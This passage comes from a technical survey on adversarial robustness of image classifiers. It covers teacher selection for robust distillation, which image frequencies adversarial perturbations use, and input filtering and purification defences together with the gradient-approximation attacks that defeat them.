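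High entropy can be misleading, because a model that gives every class the same probability has the highest possible entropy but gives the student nothing to learn from. All 19 teachers had already proved robust under AutoAttack. When Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with RSLAD, its last checkpoint reached 43.92% under AutoAttack with labels softened only by fixed label smoothing, compared with 51.32% with a robust teacher's labels. Raising the temperature also increases any teacher's entropy, so all teachers should be compared at temperature 1. The thresholds do not apply to datasets with a different number of classes.

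A short pilot with the real student can help compare teachers, and ARD or RSLAD takes little enough compute for this. The main risk is stopping too early. In Lee and Chung's runs, robust accuracy peaked around epochs 100 to 110, just after the learning rate fell, so a 60-epoch pilot at the original learning rate would have made the bad teachers look fine. A shorter schedule has to lower the learning rate earlier and continue well past the drop, and even then it may not rank the teachers in the same order as a full run.

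A fall of several points in robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints suggests that the teacher is too confident for this student. A small fall is weak evidence by itself, because the best score may also be low. When Zi and colleagues used labels from an ordinary, non-robust teacher, AutoAttack accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but from a best score of 42.87%. Choosing the best checkpoint on the test images inflates its score, so the builder should use a held-out validation set instead. If the comparison uses PGD, the builder should confirm the result with AutoAttack in case the student's gradients are masked.

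Training a TRADES baseline is better than relying on published TRADES scores, which differ by about three points between papers. The baseline can also serve as the reference network for the entropy check. It needs the same extras as the student, especially parameter averaging, or their effect will be mistaken for the teacher's.

If every candidate fails, the builder can use SAAD's weights or adjust the teacher. *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first distils a student in the usual way and freezes it. It then retrains the teacher to match the student's outputs on clean images and on the perturbed images where the two networks disagree most. For clean images, it takes the targets from copies perturbed to lower the student's error, which reduces the risk of passing on the student's mistakes. The student then resumes training with the revised teacher. Li, Liu and colleagues report better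 robustness in most of the settings they tested. The method fits Lee and Chung's account because it moves the teacher towards outputs that the student can reproduce. However, it requires access to the teacher's parameters and another round of training for the larger network.

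## Which image frequencies adversarial perturbations use

Filtering out high frequencies stops an attack only if the attack depends on them, and many attacks don't. The frequencies in a perturbation vary with the images, the model and the attack method, and an attacker who expects a filter can use the frequencies it keeps. After deciding how to train the target model, a builder should therefore find out which frequencies the model is vulnerable to before choosing a filter.

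### Reading a frequency band

A frequency transform rewrites pixel values as amounts of fixed wave patterns, without losing information. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) uses cosine waves. For a row of $N$ pixel values $x_0, \ldots, x_{N-1}$, the amount of frequency $k$ is

$$g_k = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}$$

where $\lambda_0 = \sqrt{1/N}$ and every other $\lambda_k$ is $\sqrt{2/N}$. At $k = 0$ the cosine is constant, so $g_0$ reflects average brightness. A higher $k$ means faster variation. Here are the amounts for a smooth row of four pixels and for two perturbations that an attacker might add to it:

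| Row | $g_0$ | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels (100, 110, 120, 130) | 230 | −22.3 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Perturbation (8, −8, 8, −8) | 0 | 6.1 | 0 | 14.8 |
| Perturbation (8, 8, −8, −8) | 0 | 14.8 | 0 | −6.1 |

The energy of a row is the sum of its squared amounts. The alternating perturbation has 85% of its energy at the highest frequency, while the other has 85% at $k = 1$. Both change every pixel by 8, so a limit on the L-infinity norm does not restrict which frequencies an attacker uses.

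A picture varies in two directions, so its DCT is a square table with the lowest frequencies in the top left corner. The Fourier transform uses sines as well as cosines, so it also records each wave's phase, or position. Plots of it usually put the lowest frequencies in the centre. The wavelet transform uses short waves that cover only part of the picture, so it shows roughly where a detail lies but separates frequencies less finely. Wavelet-packet analysis splits the picture into a low and a high frequency band, then keeps splitting each band in the same way.

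A low-pass filter keeps the frequencies below some cutoff, and a high-pass filter keeps those above it.

### The argument for removing high frequencies

The case for a low-pass filter has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Adversarial perturbations lie mainly in high frequencies.
2. The information that identifies the class lies mainly in low frequencies.
3. Removing the high frequencies therefore removes the perturbation and keeps the class.

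The conclusion also assumes that attackers will keep using high frequencies after the defender installs the filter.

The first premise comes partly from human vision. *It Is All About Data*, a 2023 survey, explains that people classify pictures mostly by their low frequencies and barely notice high ones, so a perturbation that people overlook should be high-frequency. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) call this a fallacy in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*. They think the early success of blurring and JPEG compression, mostly on CIFAR-10, made the premise look better founded than it was.

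### Where perturbations lie

The first premise is partly true of CIFAR-10. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) attacked the test images with PGD and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. Against an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations contained about equal amounts of every frequency. They are therefore high-frequency only compared with natural images, whose energy is mostly in low frequencies. In *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023) suggest that this difference arises because typical attacks contain no term that controls frequency.

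Wavelet packets seem to give stronger support. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) split clean and attacked images into frequency bands and measured the cosine similarity between the two versions of each band. A similarity of 1 means that the two versions differ at most in overall strength. Across three datasets, four networks and two attacks, the similarity averaged 0.9989 in the low half of the spectrum and 0.7826 in the high half. After two more rounds of splitting, the lowest similarity was 0.6473, in the upper part of a low-frequency band, compared with 0.7702 in the highest band.

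If the perturbation is unrelated to the picture, the similarity in a band depends on how large the perturbation is relative to the clean content there. A similarity of 0.7826 means that it is about 80% as large, and 0.9989 means about 5%. A band with low similarity therefore may not contain most of the perturbation. If the clean content is more than 17 times larger in the low half, the low half contains more of it. The band with the lowest similarity is also not necessarily the most useful to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues also built a query attack that changes only chosen bands. Against a CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded 95.5% of the time using only the lowest-frequency band of the eight, where the average similarity was 0.9996, and 63.7% of the time using only the band with the lowest similarity.

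The first premise holds less well on larger images. Maiya and colleagues measured how strongly each frequency of a PGD perturbation affected the network's highest logit. The influential frequencies were mostly high in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but low and middle in ordinary Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet networks. The pattern persisted when they changed the architecture, the image size and the norm of the attack.

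The frequencies used also depend on the attack method. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) perturbs the compressed code from which a generator network rebuilds the image, rather than the pixels, and the resulting perturbations have most of their energy near zero frequency. Results conflict for models that combine images and text. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that attacks on CLIP were inefficient when confined to low frequencies. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), low-frequency and high-frequency PGD attacks on vision-language models did about equally well, scoring 79.0% and 82.3% on one measure of success and 95.5% and 94.8% on another.

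### Where the class information lies

Classifiers can use both low and high frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. One network, given only low frequencies that look like blobs of colour, still classified over 30% of test images correctly across 1,000 classes. Another, given only high frequencies that are nearly invisible to people, reached 50%. A milder low-pass filter, applied in both training and testing, lowered accuracy on clean images from 96.3% to 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 70.8% on ImageNet.

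Low frequencies matter much more on some datasets than on others. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images from which they had deleted 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny-ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter had little or no effect, except on CIFAR-10. The argument for filtering depends on both premises being true of the same data, but the first is most accurate for CIFAR-10 and the second for ImageNet.

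The comparison with human vision is also only approximate. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) added noise to one frequency band at a time and measured how well people and networks recognised objects. People relied on a narrow band in the middle of the spectrum, not on the lowest frequencies. The networks' band was two to four times wider.

### What a low-pass filter changes

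Training a model on filtered images can reduce transfer from a surrogate trained on unfiltered ones. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, trained some models on low-pass-filtered images and others on ordinary ones, then tested transfer between them. With stronger filters, fewer adversarial examples transferred in either direction. This held for CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

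The filtered models still had adversarial examples, but the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, whereas those crafted on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model covered the whole spectrum. An attacker who suspects a filter can therefore put the same filter in front of the surrogate. Yin and colleagues expected such attacks to work because their ordinary networks were sensitive to noise at all but the very lowest frequencies, and a low-pass filter lets many of those frequencies through.

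### Low-frequency attacks on the NeurIPS 2017 defences

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested what happens when the attacker avoids high frequencies. Earlier attacks had done well with low-frequency perturbations, but this could have been because a smaller search space makes any attack easier. To separate the two explanations, they limited the attack to different sets of frequencies of the same size. Their mask acts on the DCT of the perturbation:

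$$\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta) = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(M \odot \mathrm{DCT}(\delta)\big)$$

The mask $M$ is a table of ones and zeros that marks which frequencies to keep, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and IDCT converts the result back into pixels. The masks kept low, middle, high or random frequencies. In the main comparison, each kept $128 \times 128$ of the $299 \times 299$ frequencies, or about 18%. The underlying attack was the momentum iterative method, which follows a running average of gradients and won the attack track of a 2017 NeurIPS competition.

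The top four defences from the same competition each put a preprocessor in front of a group of classifiers, and every group included the same adversarially trained ImageNet model. Sharma and colleagues attacked this model alone and behind each of the four preprocessors: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of geometric changes such as rotation and zoom, and median smoothing. They also attacked an undefended model, NASNet. For the transfer attacks, they used four surrogates, which were an ordinary model, a group of three ordinary models, an adversarially trained model and a group of three adversarially trained models. The perturbation limit for untargeted attacks was 16/255.

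Perturbations restricted to low frequencies outperformed those restricted to middle, high or random sets of frequencies in every setting, so the smaller search space does not explain their advantage. Untargeted low-frequency attacks also transferred much better than attacks with no frequency restriction, averaged over the 20 pairs of surrogate and defended target. The preprocessors added almost no protection against low-frequency attacks. Low-frequency examples crafted on the adversarially trained model succeeded just as often with the competition's winning denoiser in place as without it.

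The adversarially trained model was about as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended NASNet, and the difference nearly disappeared when the surrogate was also adversarially trained. Restricting perturbations to low frequencies did not help attacks transfer between undefended models, because those models also share weaknesses at other frequencies. Targeted attacks rarely transferred to the defended models with or without this restriction, even at a perturbation size of 32/255.

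The result did not carry over to CIFAR-10. There the target was a model that had undergone PGD adversarial training and misclassified 12.9% of clean images. With a limit of 8/255, restricting the frequencies only weakened the attack:

| Frequencies kept | White-box success | Transfer from an adversarially trained surrogate | Transfer from an ordinary surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
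| 16 × 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the small size of CIFAR-10 images, which leaves little variety in the spectrum. In the table, attacks crafted on an ordinary surrogate raised the error rate by only 1.5 points, compared with about 25 for those crafted on an adversarially trained one.

The ImageNet finding has two limits. People could see the low-frequency perturbations at 16/255, although they still recognised the pictures. The finding may also depend on how defenders did adversarial training in 2017. Maiya and colleagues later trained ImageNet networks with a different method and found that this method improved robustness across the whole spectrum. Adversarial training can therefore leave a low-frequency gap, but it may not always do so.

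### How the data, architecture and training change the weak frequencies

Bernhard and colleagues showed how much depends on the data by applying the same training constraint to several datasets. Their loss penalises the model when filtering an image changes its logits $z$:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y, S(x)\big) + \lambda_1 \big\|z(x) - z(x^{\text{low}})\big\|_2^2 + \lambda_2 \big\|z(x) - z(x^{\text{high}})\big\|_2^2$$

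Here $S(x)$ is the model's output, and $x^{\text{low}}$ and $x^{\text{high}}$ are low-pass and high-pass versions of the image. Using only the first penalty makes the model rely on low frequencies. These are the best accuracies under a white-box PGD attack with a limit of 0.03, or about 8/255:

| Dataset | One penalty | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| ImageNet subset | 0% | 36% |

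The 41% came from the low-frequency penalty, and even on SVHN a different cutoff gave 0%. Bernhard and colleagues attribute the contrast to the useful information being mostly in low frequencies for SVHN but across the spectrum for the other two datasets. Adding the penalties to adversarial training also helped, though less than using them alone. On SVHN, robust accuracy rose from 54% to 66% and clean accuracy fell by about a percentage point. The penalties that worked best alone were not the ones that worked best with adversarial training, so a developer would have to retest them with each training method.

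The frequencies an attack uses also depend on the model's architecture. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that attacks on convolutional networks mainly use middle and high frequencies, while attacks on transformers use low and middle ones. This is consistent with Shao's finding in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) that transformers learn fewer high-frequency patterns. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) warns that common gradient attacks favour high frequencies and may therefore make transformers look more robust than they are. When the attack could change the spectrum directly, transformers were especially vulnerable to phase shifts in low frequencies. A low-pass filter is therefore a doubtful defence for a transformer, since it lets low-frequency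 perturbations through.

Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Perturbations made against one network left a grid-shaped pattern in the frequency spectrum. This pattern was nearly the same for every image and largely independent of the attack, but it differed between architectures. A transfer attacker crafts the perturbation on the surrogate, so the perturbation's spectrum probably reflects the surrogate's architecture more than the target's. A filter that the defender fits to perturbations made against the target may therefore not remove the attacker's perturbation.

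Adversarial training usually moves a CIFAR-10 model's weakness towards low frequencies. In Yin and colleagues' tests, it made the network much more resistant to high-frequency noise but less resistant to noise at the lowest frequencies, where it made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary network. A low-pass filter may therefore add little protection to a model trained with adversarial distillation, although none of these studies tested a distilled student. The shift is smaller on larger images, since Maiya and colleagues found that ImageNet networks already favoured low frequencies before adversarial training.

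Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether relying on particular frequencies makes a model robust. They first examined existing networks that had learned to imitate human brain activity. The more robust these networks were, the more they relied on the middle band that people use (correlation 0.98) and on very low frequencies (0.87). To test for causation, they trained new networks on sets in which 30% or 50% of the images had scrambled phases outside a chosen band. Training networks to rely on the middle band made them less robust. Training them to rely on low frequencies brought small gains at best, even though it changed their frequency use far more than imitating the brain had. Relying on low frequencies seems to be mostly a side effect of robustness and only a minor cause.

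### Measuring sensitivity band by band

A builder can combine the methods of these studies into one procedure:

1. **Choose images and bands.** Take about 1,000 test images that the model classifies correctly, and divide the spectrum into octaves, where each band ends at twice the frequency at which it starts.
2. **Add noise at one frequency at a time.** Add a single wave of fixed L2 norm to each image, with a random sign, and record the error rate. Repeating this for every frequency gives what Yin and colleagues call a Fourier heat map.
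3. **Attack one band at a time.** Run PGD, but apply the DCT mask to the gradient at every step so that the perturbation stays in the band. Record the accuracy for each band and for an attack with no mask.
4. **Repeat the attacks on surrogates.** Craft the masked examples on several surrogates and send them to the target. Include an adversarially trained surrogate and one with the planned filter.
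5. **Plot the spectrum of the unmasked attacks.** Average the size of each frequency over the perturbations. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) then rescales every spectrum to run from 0 to 1, which makes the shapes comparable but hides differences in total size.

The noise test measures average behaviour, so a model can pass it in a frequency band where an attack still succeeds. The test also usually uses large perturbations. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used a norm of 4, which for a typical wave means a peak of about 45/255 in each colour channel. Staying within 8/255 would require a norm of about 0.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 5 for a 224 × 224 image.

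Each octave of a two-dimensional spectrum has about four times as many frequencies as the one below it, so a flat spectrum appears to have more energy at high frequencies when energy is summed by octave. Dividing by the number of frequencies in each band corrects this. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so measuring a perturbation relative to the clean image exaggerates its high frequencies, as in the wavelet-packet study. It is best to report absolute and relative energy separately, and to give the noise or attack the same norm in every band.

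Many attacks take the sign of the gradient, which moves energy out of the chosen band. In the four-pixel example, the wave at $k = 1$ is (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65). Taking the sign of each value gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which has 15% of its energy at the highest frequency. Maiya and colleagues note this problem in their own L-infinity attacks. Their L2 version avoids it by dividing the masked gradient by its length instead of taking the sign.

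Clipping has a similar effect. If the first two pixels have the value 250, the perturbation (8, 8, −8, −8) becomes (5, 5, −8, −8), because no pixel can exceed 255. The perturbation now lowers the average brightness, which is a change at zero frequency. Scaling down the whole perturbation until it fits keeps it inside the band. If the test clips anyway, the builder should compute the spectrum from the final image minus the original.

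Studies that handle colour differently can be impossible to compare. Yin and colleagues transform the red, green and blue channels separately, whereas Kapoor and colleagues treat colour as a third axis of the transform. Neither approach matches a filter that separates brightness from colour, as JPEG does. Raising all three channels equally changes only brightness, while raising red and lowering green mostly changes colour. Such a filter may treat these two perturbations very differently, so the test should use the same colour space as the planned filter.

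The most useful comparison for choosing a filter is between the unmasked attack and an attack restricted to the frequency bands the filter would keep. If both succeed about equally often, the filter will do little to stop an attacker who knows about it.

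## Filtering and purifying the input before classification

An input filter alters the image before classification to remove the perturbation while keeping the subject. If $g$ is the filter and $f$ the classifier, the defended system outputs $f(g(x))$. Most filters work with an existing classifier, so they are easy to add. Their published scores depend mainly on whether the attacker took the filter into account. Attacks designed with the filter in mind broke the best-known early filters, but a filter can still stop an attacker who crafts examples on a surrogate that lacks one.

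### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a defence that resizes each 299 × 299 pixel picture to a random size between 299 and 330, then randomly pads it with zeros to 331 × 331. For every picture, the system draws anew from 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The method needs no retraining and barely increases running time. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures that four networks all classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to between 97.3% and 99.3%, depending on the network.

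Xie and colleagues first tested attacks that ignored the filter. One of the networks, Inception-v3, correctly classified none of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack without the filter and 96.9% with it. For FGSM with a limit of 10/255, accuracy rose only from 33.0% to 52.4%. They attribute the difference to iterative attacks overfitting to the exact network they run on. Another likely reason is that Carlini and Wagner's examples lie just past the decision boundary. In a separate test, enlarging the picture by a single pixel restored accuracy to 97.8%.

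When the attack had to succeed on 21 fixed placements at once, accuracy fell to 62.9% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 32.8% for FGSM. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) nevertheless lists the filter in second place in the 2017 NeurIPS contest. Combined with an adversarially trained model, it scored 0.924, while the same kind of model alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. The contest version averaged results over 30 random placements per picture, which takes far more computation than the single run in the original tests.

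### Classifying the spread of answers

A random filter can change the classifier's answer from run to run, so defenders often run it many times and take a vote. *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier* (Kou, Lee and colleagues, 2019) found that voting discards useful information. One filter it studied was pixel deflection, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with neighbouring ones and then removes noise with wavelets. After 300 replacements, the vote on one handwritten 6 was "5" for both the clean and attacked versions, but the two sets of probabilities had similar shapes.

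Their distribution classifier learns to recognise these shapes. The defence runs the network on 50 to 100 random copies of the picture, makes a histogram of the probabilities for each class, and passes the histograms to this small second classifier, which trains only on clean pictures. The original network is not changed. Compared with voting, accuracy rose by an average of 1.7 points on clean MNIST images and 5.9 points on attacked ones. On CIFAR-10 the gains were 6.4 and 3.6 points. These figures are not ordinary accuracies, because Kou and colleagues counted only clean images that the network had classified correctly and attacks that had succeeded against it.

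This defence requires 50 to 100 runs of the network for each picture. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the final label, needed larger perturbations against it than against voting. Kou and colleagues did not attempt a white-box attack, partly because it would take a long time.

### One JPEG block

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies the DCT to each one. It then divides each of the 64 coefficients by a number called the quantisation step and rounds the result to a whole number, and this rounding can remove a perturbation. Decompression multiplies the rounded number by the step.

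At quality 50, JPEG uses its standard table of steps for brightness without rescaling it. The step is 16 for the DC coefficient, which represents the block's average brightness, and 99 for the highest frequency. Assume that the clean coefficients lie on the quantisation grid, meaning that each is already a whole multiple of its step. Rounding then affects only the perturbation. Here are two perturbations that both change every pixel by 4 grey levels:

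| Perturbation | Largest coefficient | Step | Coefficient ÷ step | After rounding | After decompression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift of +4 | 32 (DC) | 16 | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| Checkerboard of +4 and −4 | 26.3 (highest frequency) | 99 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

JPEG leaves the constant shift unchanged but removes the whole checkerboard, because the checkerboard's other coefficients are all below 10 and also round to zero. JPEG uses small quantization steps at low frequencies, where people notice errors, so it keeps many of the perturbations that a low-frequency attack produces.

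Clean coefficients are rarely exact multiples of the quantization step. Suppose the block already has 40 at the highest frequency. Without the checkerboard, 40 ÷ 99 rounds to 0. With it, 66.3 ÷ 99 rounds to 1, which decompresses to 99. Compression has turned a perturbation of about 26 into a change of 99, almost four times as large.

### Feature distillation

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) found that standard JPEG compression at quality 50 still let 62% of FGSM attacks on an ImageNet network succeed and lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by about 8 percentage points. They then redesigned JPEG's table of quantization steps for neural networks, in a method called *Feature Distillation* that, despite its name, uses no teacher network.

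Their main result is a condition on the step size. If no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$ grey levels, no DCT coefficient in an 8 × 8 block can change by more than $8\epsilon$. Rounding removes a change smaller than half a step, so if the clean coefficients are on the grid, a step $q$ removes every permitted perturbation when

$$q > 16\,\epsilon$$

For a limit of 8/255, every step would have to exceed 128, which is larger than any step in the standard table. To protect clean accuracy, Liu and colleagues chose much smaller steps of 20 for the 15 frequencies that vary most across clean pictures and 30 for the other 49. With these steps, the guarantee covers only perturbations of up to 1.25 grey levels.

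The method has two versions. The one-pass version rounds the coefficients once, when the system decompresses an incoming picture. The two-pass version also uses the new steps inside the camera, which puts the clean coefficients on the grid before an attacker can alter the picture. This works only if the defender controls the camera and the attacker interferes afterwards, so it does not help a service to which attackers upload their own files.

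Against six attacks computed on the MobileNet classifier alone, average accuracy was 3.5% with no defence, 21% with JPEG at quality 90, 56% with the one-pass version and about 91% with the two-pass version. Each figure comes from only 100 pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 69.5% to 68.5%, and processing took 0.16 seconds per picture instead of 0.11. Two older filters, image quilting and total variance minimisation, were far slower, at 32 and 39 seconds. Image quilting rebuilds a picture from patches of clean ones, while total variance minimisation drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly.

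### Wavelet denoising

A wavelet filter can remove small fluctuations without blurring strong edges. The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, takes the sum and the difference of two neighbouring pixels and divides both by $\sqrt{2}$. The sum goes into a coarser version of the picture, and the difference is a detail coefficient. Soft thresholding then moves every detail coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount.

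Two pixels with values 100 and 108 have a detail coefficient of 5.7, so a threshold of 6 sets it to zero and both pixels become 104. An edge between 100 and 180 has a detail coefficient of 56.6, which shrinks to 50.6, and the pixels become about 104 and 176. The edge remains, but so does any perturbation that raises both pixels by 8, because it changes only their sum. Repeating the process on the coarser image removes some more gradual variations but risks damaging the subject.

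This filter needs no training and very little computation. Its contribution to pixel deflection is hard to judge because Kou and colleagues tested only the whole procedure. They note that replacing more pixels recovers more attacked pictures but quickly reduces accuracy on clean ones.

### Wiener filtering

A Wiener filter can weaken any frequency, high or low, according to how much of it comes from the perturbation. Kapoor and colleagues used one to protect their street-scene networks. For each frequency $k$, the filter multiplies the picture's Fourier coefficient by

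$$G_k = \frac{|X_k|^2}{|X_k|^2 + |R_k|^2}$$

where $|X_k|^2$ is the power of the clean picture and $|R_k|^2$ is the power of the perturbation. If the clean picture has nine times the perturbation's power at some frequency, the filter keeps 90% of the coefficient. If the powers are equal, it keeps half.

The defender does not know either power for a new picture, so Kapoor and colleagues attacked 2,975 training pictures, calculated $G$ for each one and averaged the results. A second average, over several attacks, is optional. Applying the filter takes one Fourier transform, one multiplication per coefficient and one inverse transform.

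They scored the networks by mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. The filter lowered the score by about 0.5 points on clean pictures, but raised it on attacked pictures by an average of 6 points for one network and 3 for the other. JPEG at quality 90, median blurring and two other simple filters helped little. A filter fitted to a single attack raised the scores more, by 8 and 3.4 points across all the attacks. However, all these attacks used the target's own gradients, so the gains may not hold against attacks built on a surrogate with another architecture.

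### Learned denoisers

Instead of a fixed formula, a defender can train a second network to clean the picture. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), by Fangzhou Liao and colleagues, won the 2017 NeurIPS defence contest. An ordinary denoiser learns to match the clean picture pixel by pixel, but it always leaves small errors, and these can grow as they pass through the classifier's layers. HGD's training loss instead compares the classifier's own high-level outputs for the denoised picture and the clean one:

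$$L_{\text{HGD}} = \big\| f_l(g(x+\delta)) - f_l(x) \big\|_1$$

Here $f_l$ is the output of a late layer, such as the logits. The denoiser $g$ learns from pairs of clean and attacked images, while the classifier stays fixed.

The neural representation purifier (NRP), by Muzammal Naseer and colleagues, needs no class labels. It creates its training perturbations by pushing a picture's internal features in a pretrained network as far as possible from those of the clean version. The purifier then learns to remove these perturbations. Its loss compares the purified picture's features and pixels with those of the clean picture, and a third term comes from a critic network trained to distinguish purified pictures from real ones. Because NRP's training attack does not use the target classifier's labels or decision boundary, the same purifier can protect several classifiers. Both HGD and NRP require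 a pass through an additional network for each classification.

Shah, Raval and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, gave a small denoising network three extra inputs: the magnitude and phase of the picture's Fourier transform, and a map of local randomness. An ImageNet classifier then correctly labelled 80.3% of the denoised FGSM examples and 69.2% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack. The test is weak because the denoiser was trained on the same four attacks it was tested on, the attacks were computed on the classifier without the denoiser, and the data came from only 1,000 pictures in ten classes.

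### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a network that generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses one as a purifier. It first adds enough random noise to drown the perturbation, then has the diffusion model remove the noise and the perturbation together. The noisy picture at time $t$ is

$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, z$$

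where $z$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Suppose $\alpha_t = 0.8$ and pixel values run from −1 to 1. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.45. A perturbation of 8/255 on the usual scale becomes 0.063 on this one and shrinks to 0.056, so the noise is about eight times larger. Adding more noise hides the perturbation better but also erases more of the picture, and the model may then invent the missing details incorrectly.

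Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested this method on attacks that change a picture's spectrum directly. The attacks could scale the magnitude of each frequency, shift its phase, change pixel values, or do all three. On ImageNet, with noise added up to $t = 0.15$, accuracy was as follows:

| Classifier | Clean | Clean, purified | Attacked (average) | Attacked, purified (average) |
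|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 70.1% | 7.5% | 65.6% |
| ViT-B (a transformer) | 80.5% | 76.0% | 0.9% | 74.7% |
| Swin-B (a transformer) | 84.6% | 78.8% | 0.01% | 77.3% |

Purification worked about equally well against all the attack types. Unlike a low-pass filter, it also worked against the lower-frequency perturbations that attacks on transformers produce. Reducing the noise to $t = 0.1$ improved ResNet-50's clean accuracy but made it less robust.

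The attack computed its perturbations from the classifier alone, so these scores apply only to an attacker who ignores the purifier. Amerehi and Healy also report that purification beat adversarial training, by 66.2% to 39.5% for ResNet-50. The comparison is unfair because the attack targeted the adversarially trained classifier directly but did not include the purifier.

The main practical drawback is the amount of computation. Each step covered 0.001 units of time, so purifying one picture took about 150 steps, each of which runs a large network. That may be acceptable for checking occasional uploads but not for video from a moving car.

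### Attacks that go through the filter

An attacker who knows about a filter wants the gradient of the whole system, $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the filter and $f$ is the classifier. If the filter is a smooth function, as most learned denoisers are, ordinary software can calculate this gradient. Rounding and randomness make the calculation harder, and for a time many defenders took this difficulty as a sign of robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how to overcome both.

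Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. With a step of 16, the coefficients 30 and 31 both become 32, so a small change appears to have no effect. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this by running the real filter forwards and replacing it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. A good filter hardly changes a clean picture, so the simplest approximation is to treat it as if it did nothing:

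$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The attacker filters the picture, calculates the classifier's gradient at the filtered picture, and applies that gradient to the unfiltered one. Each step is slightly wrong, but the attack still makes progress over many steps.

Against random filters, the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the attacker samples several random versions of the filter, calculates a gradient for each and follows the average gradient. The resulting perturbation works for most random draws, so the attacker does not need to guess which one the defender will use.

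| Filter | Dataset | Accuracy in the defenders' tests | Accuracy under BPDA or EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five filters, including JPEG and quilting | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

PixelDefend, an early purifier, uses a generative model to search for a more probable image close to the input. The PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack through the whole system as requiring too much computation, and Xie and colleagues called an attack on all their random placements "computationally impossible". Both defences later failed. The difficulty of attacking a diffusion model with 150 random steps, or a distribution classifier with 100 copies, is therefore poor evidence that either is robust.

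Liu and colleagues tested the one-pass version of feature distillation against BPDA, and it kept 10% accuracy on an Inception-v3 classifier. Tripling the steps to 60 and 90 raised this to 60%. Their abstract reports a loss of about 1% in clean accuracy alongside the 60%, but their results table shows a fall from 78% to 74%. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from the attack's weakness, because BPDA approximates the defence as doing nothing, which is less accurate when larger steps change the picture more.

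The Wiener filter also outperformed the other individual filters under BPDA. But it only multiplies each frequency by a fixed number, so an attacker can calculate its gradient exactly, apart from any final rounding. Kapoor and colleagues' test may therefore have been easier to withstand than a proper white-box attack.

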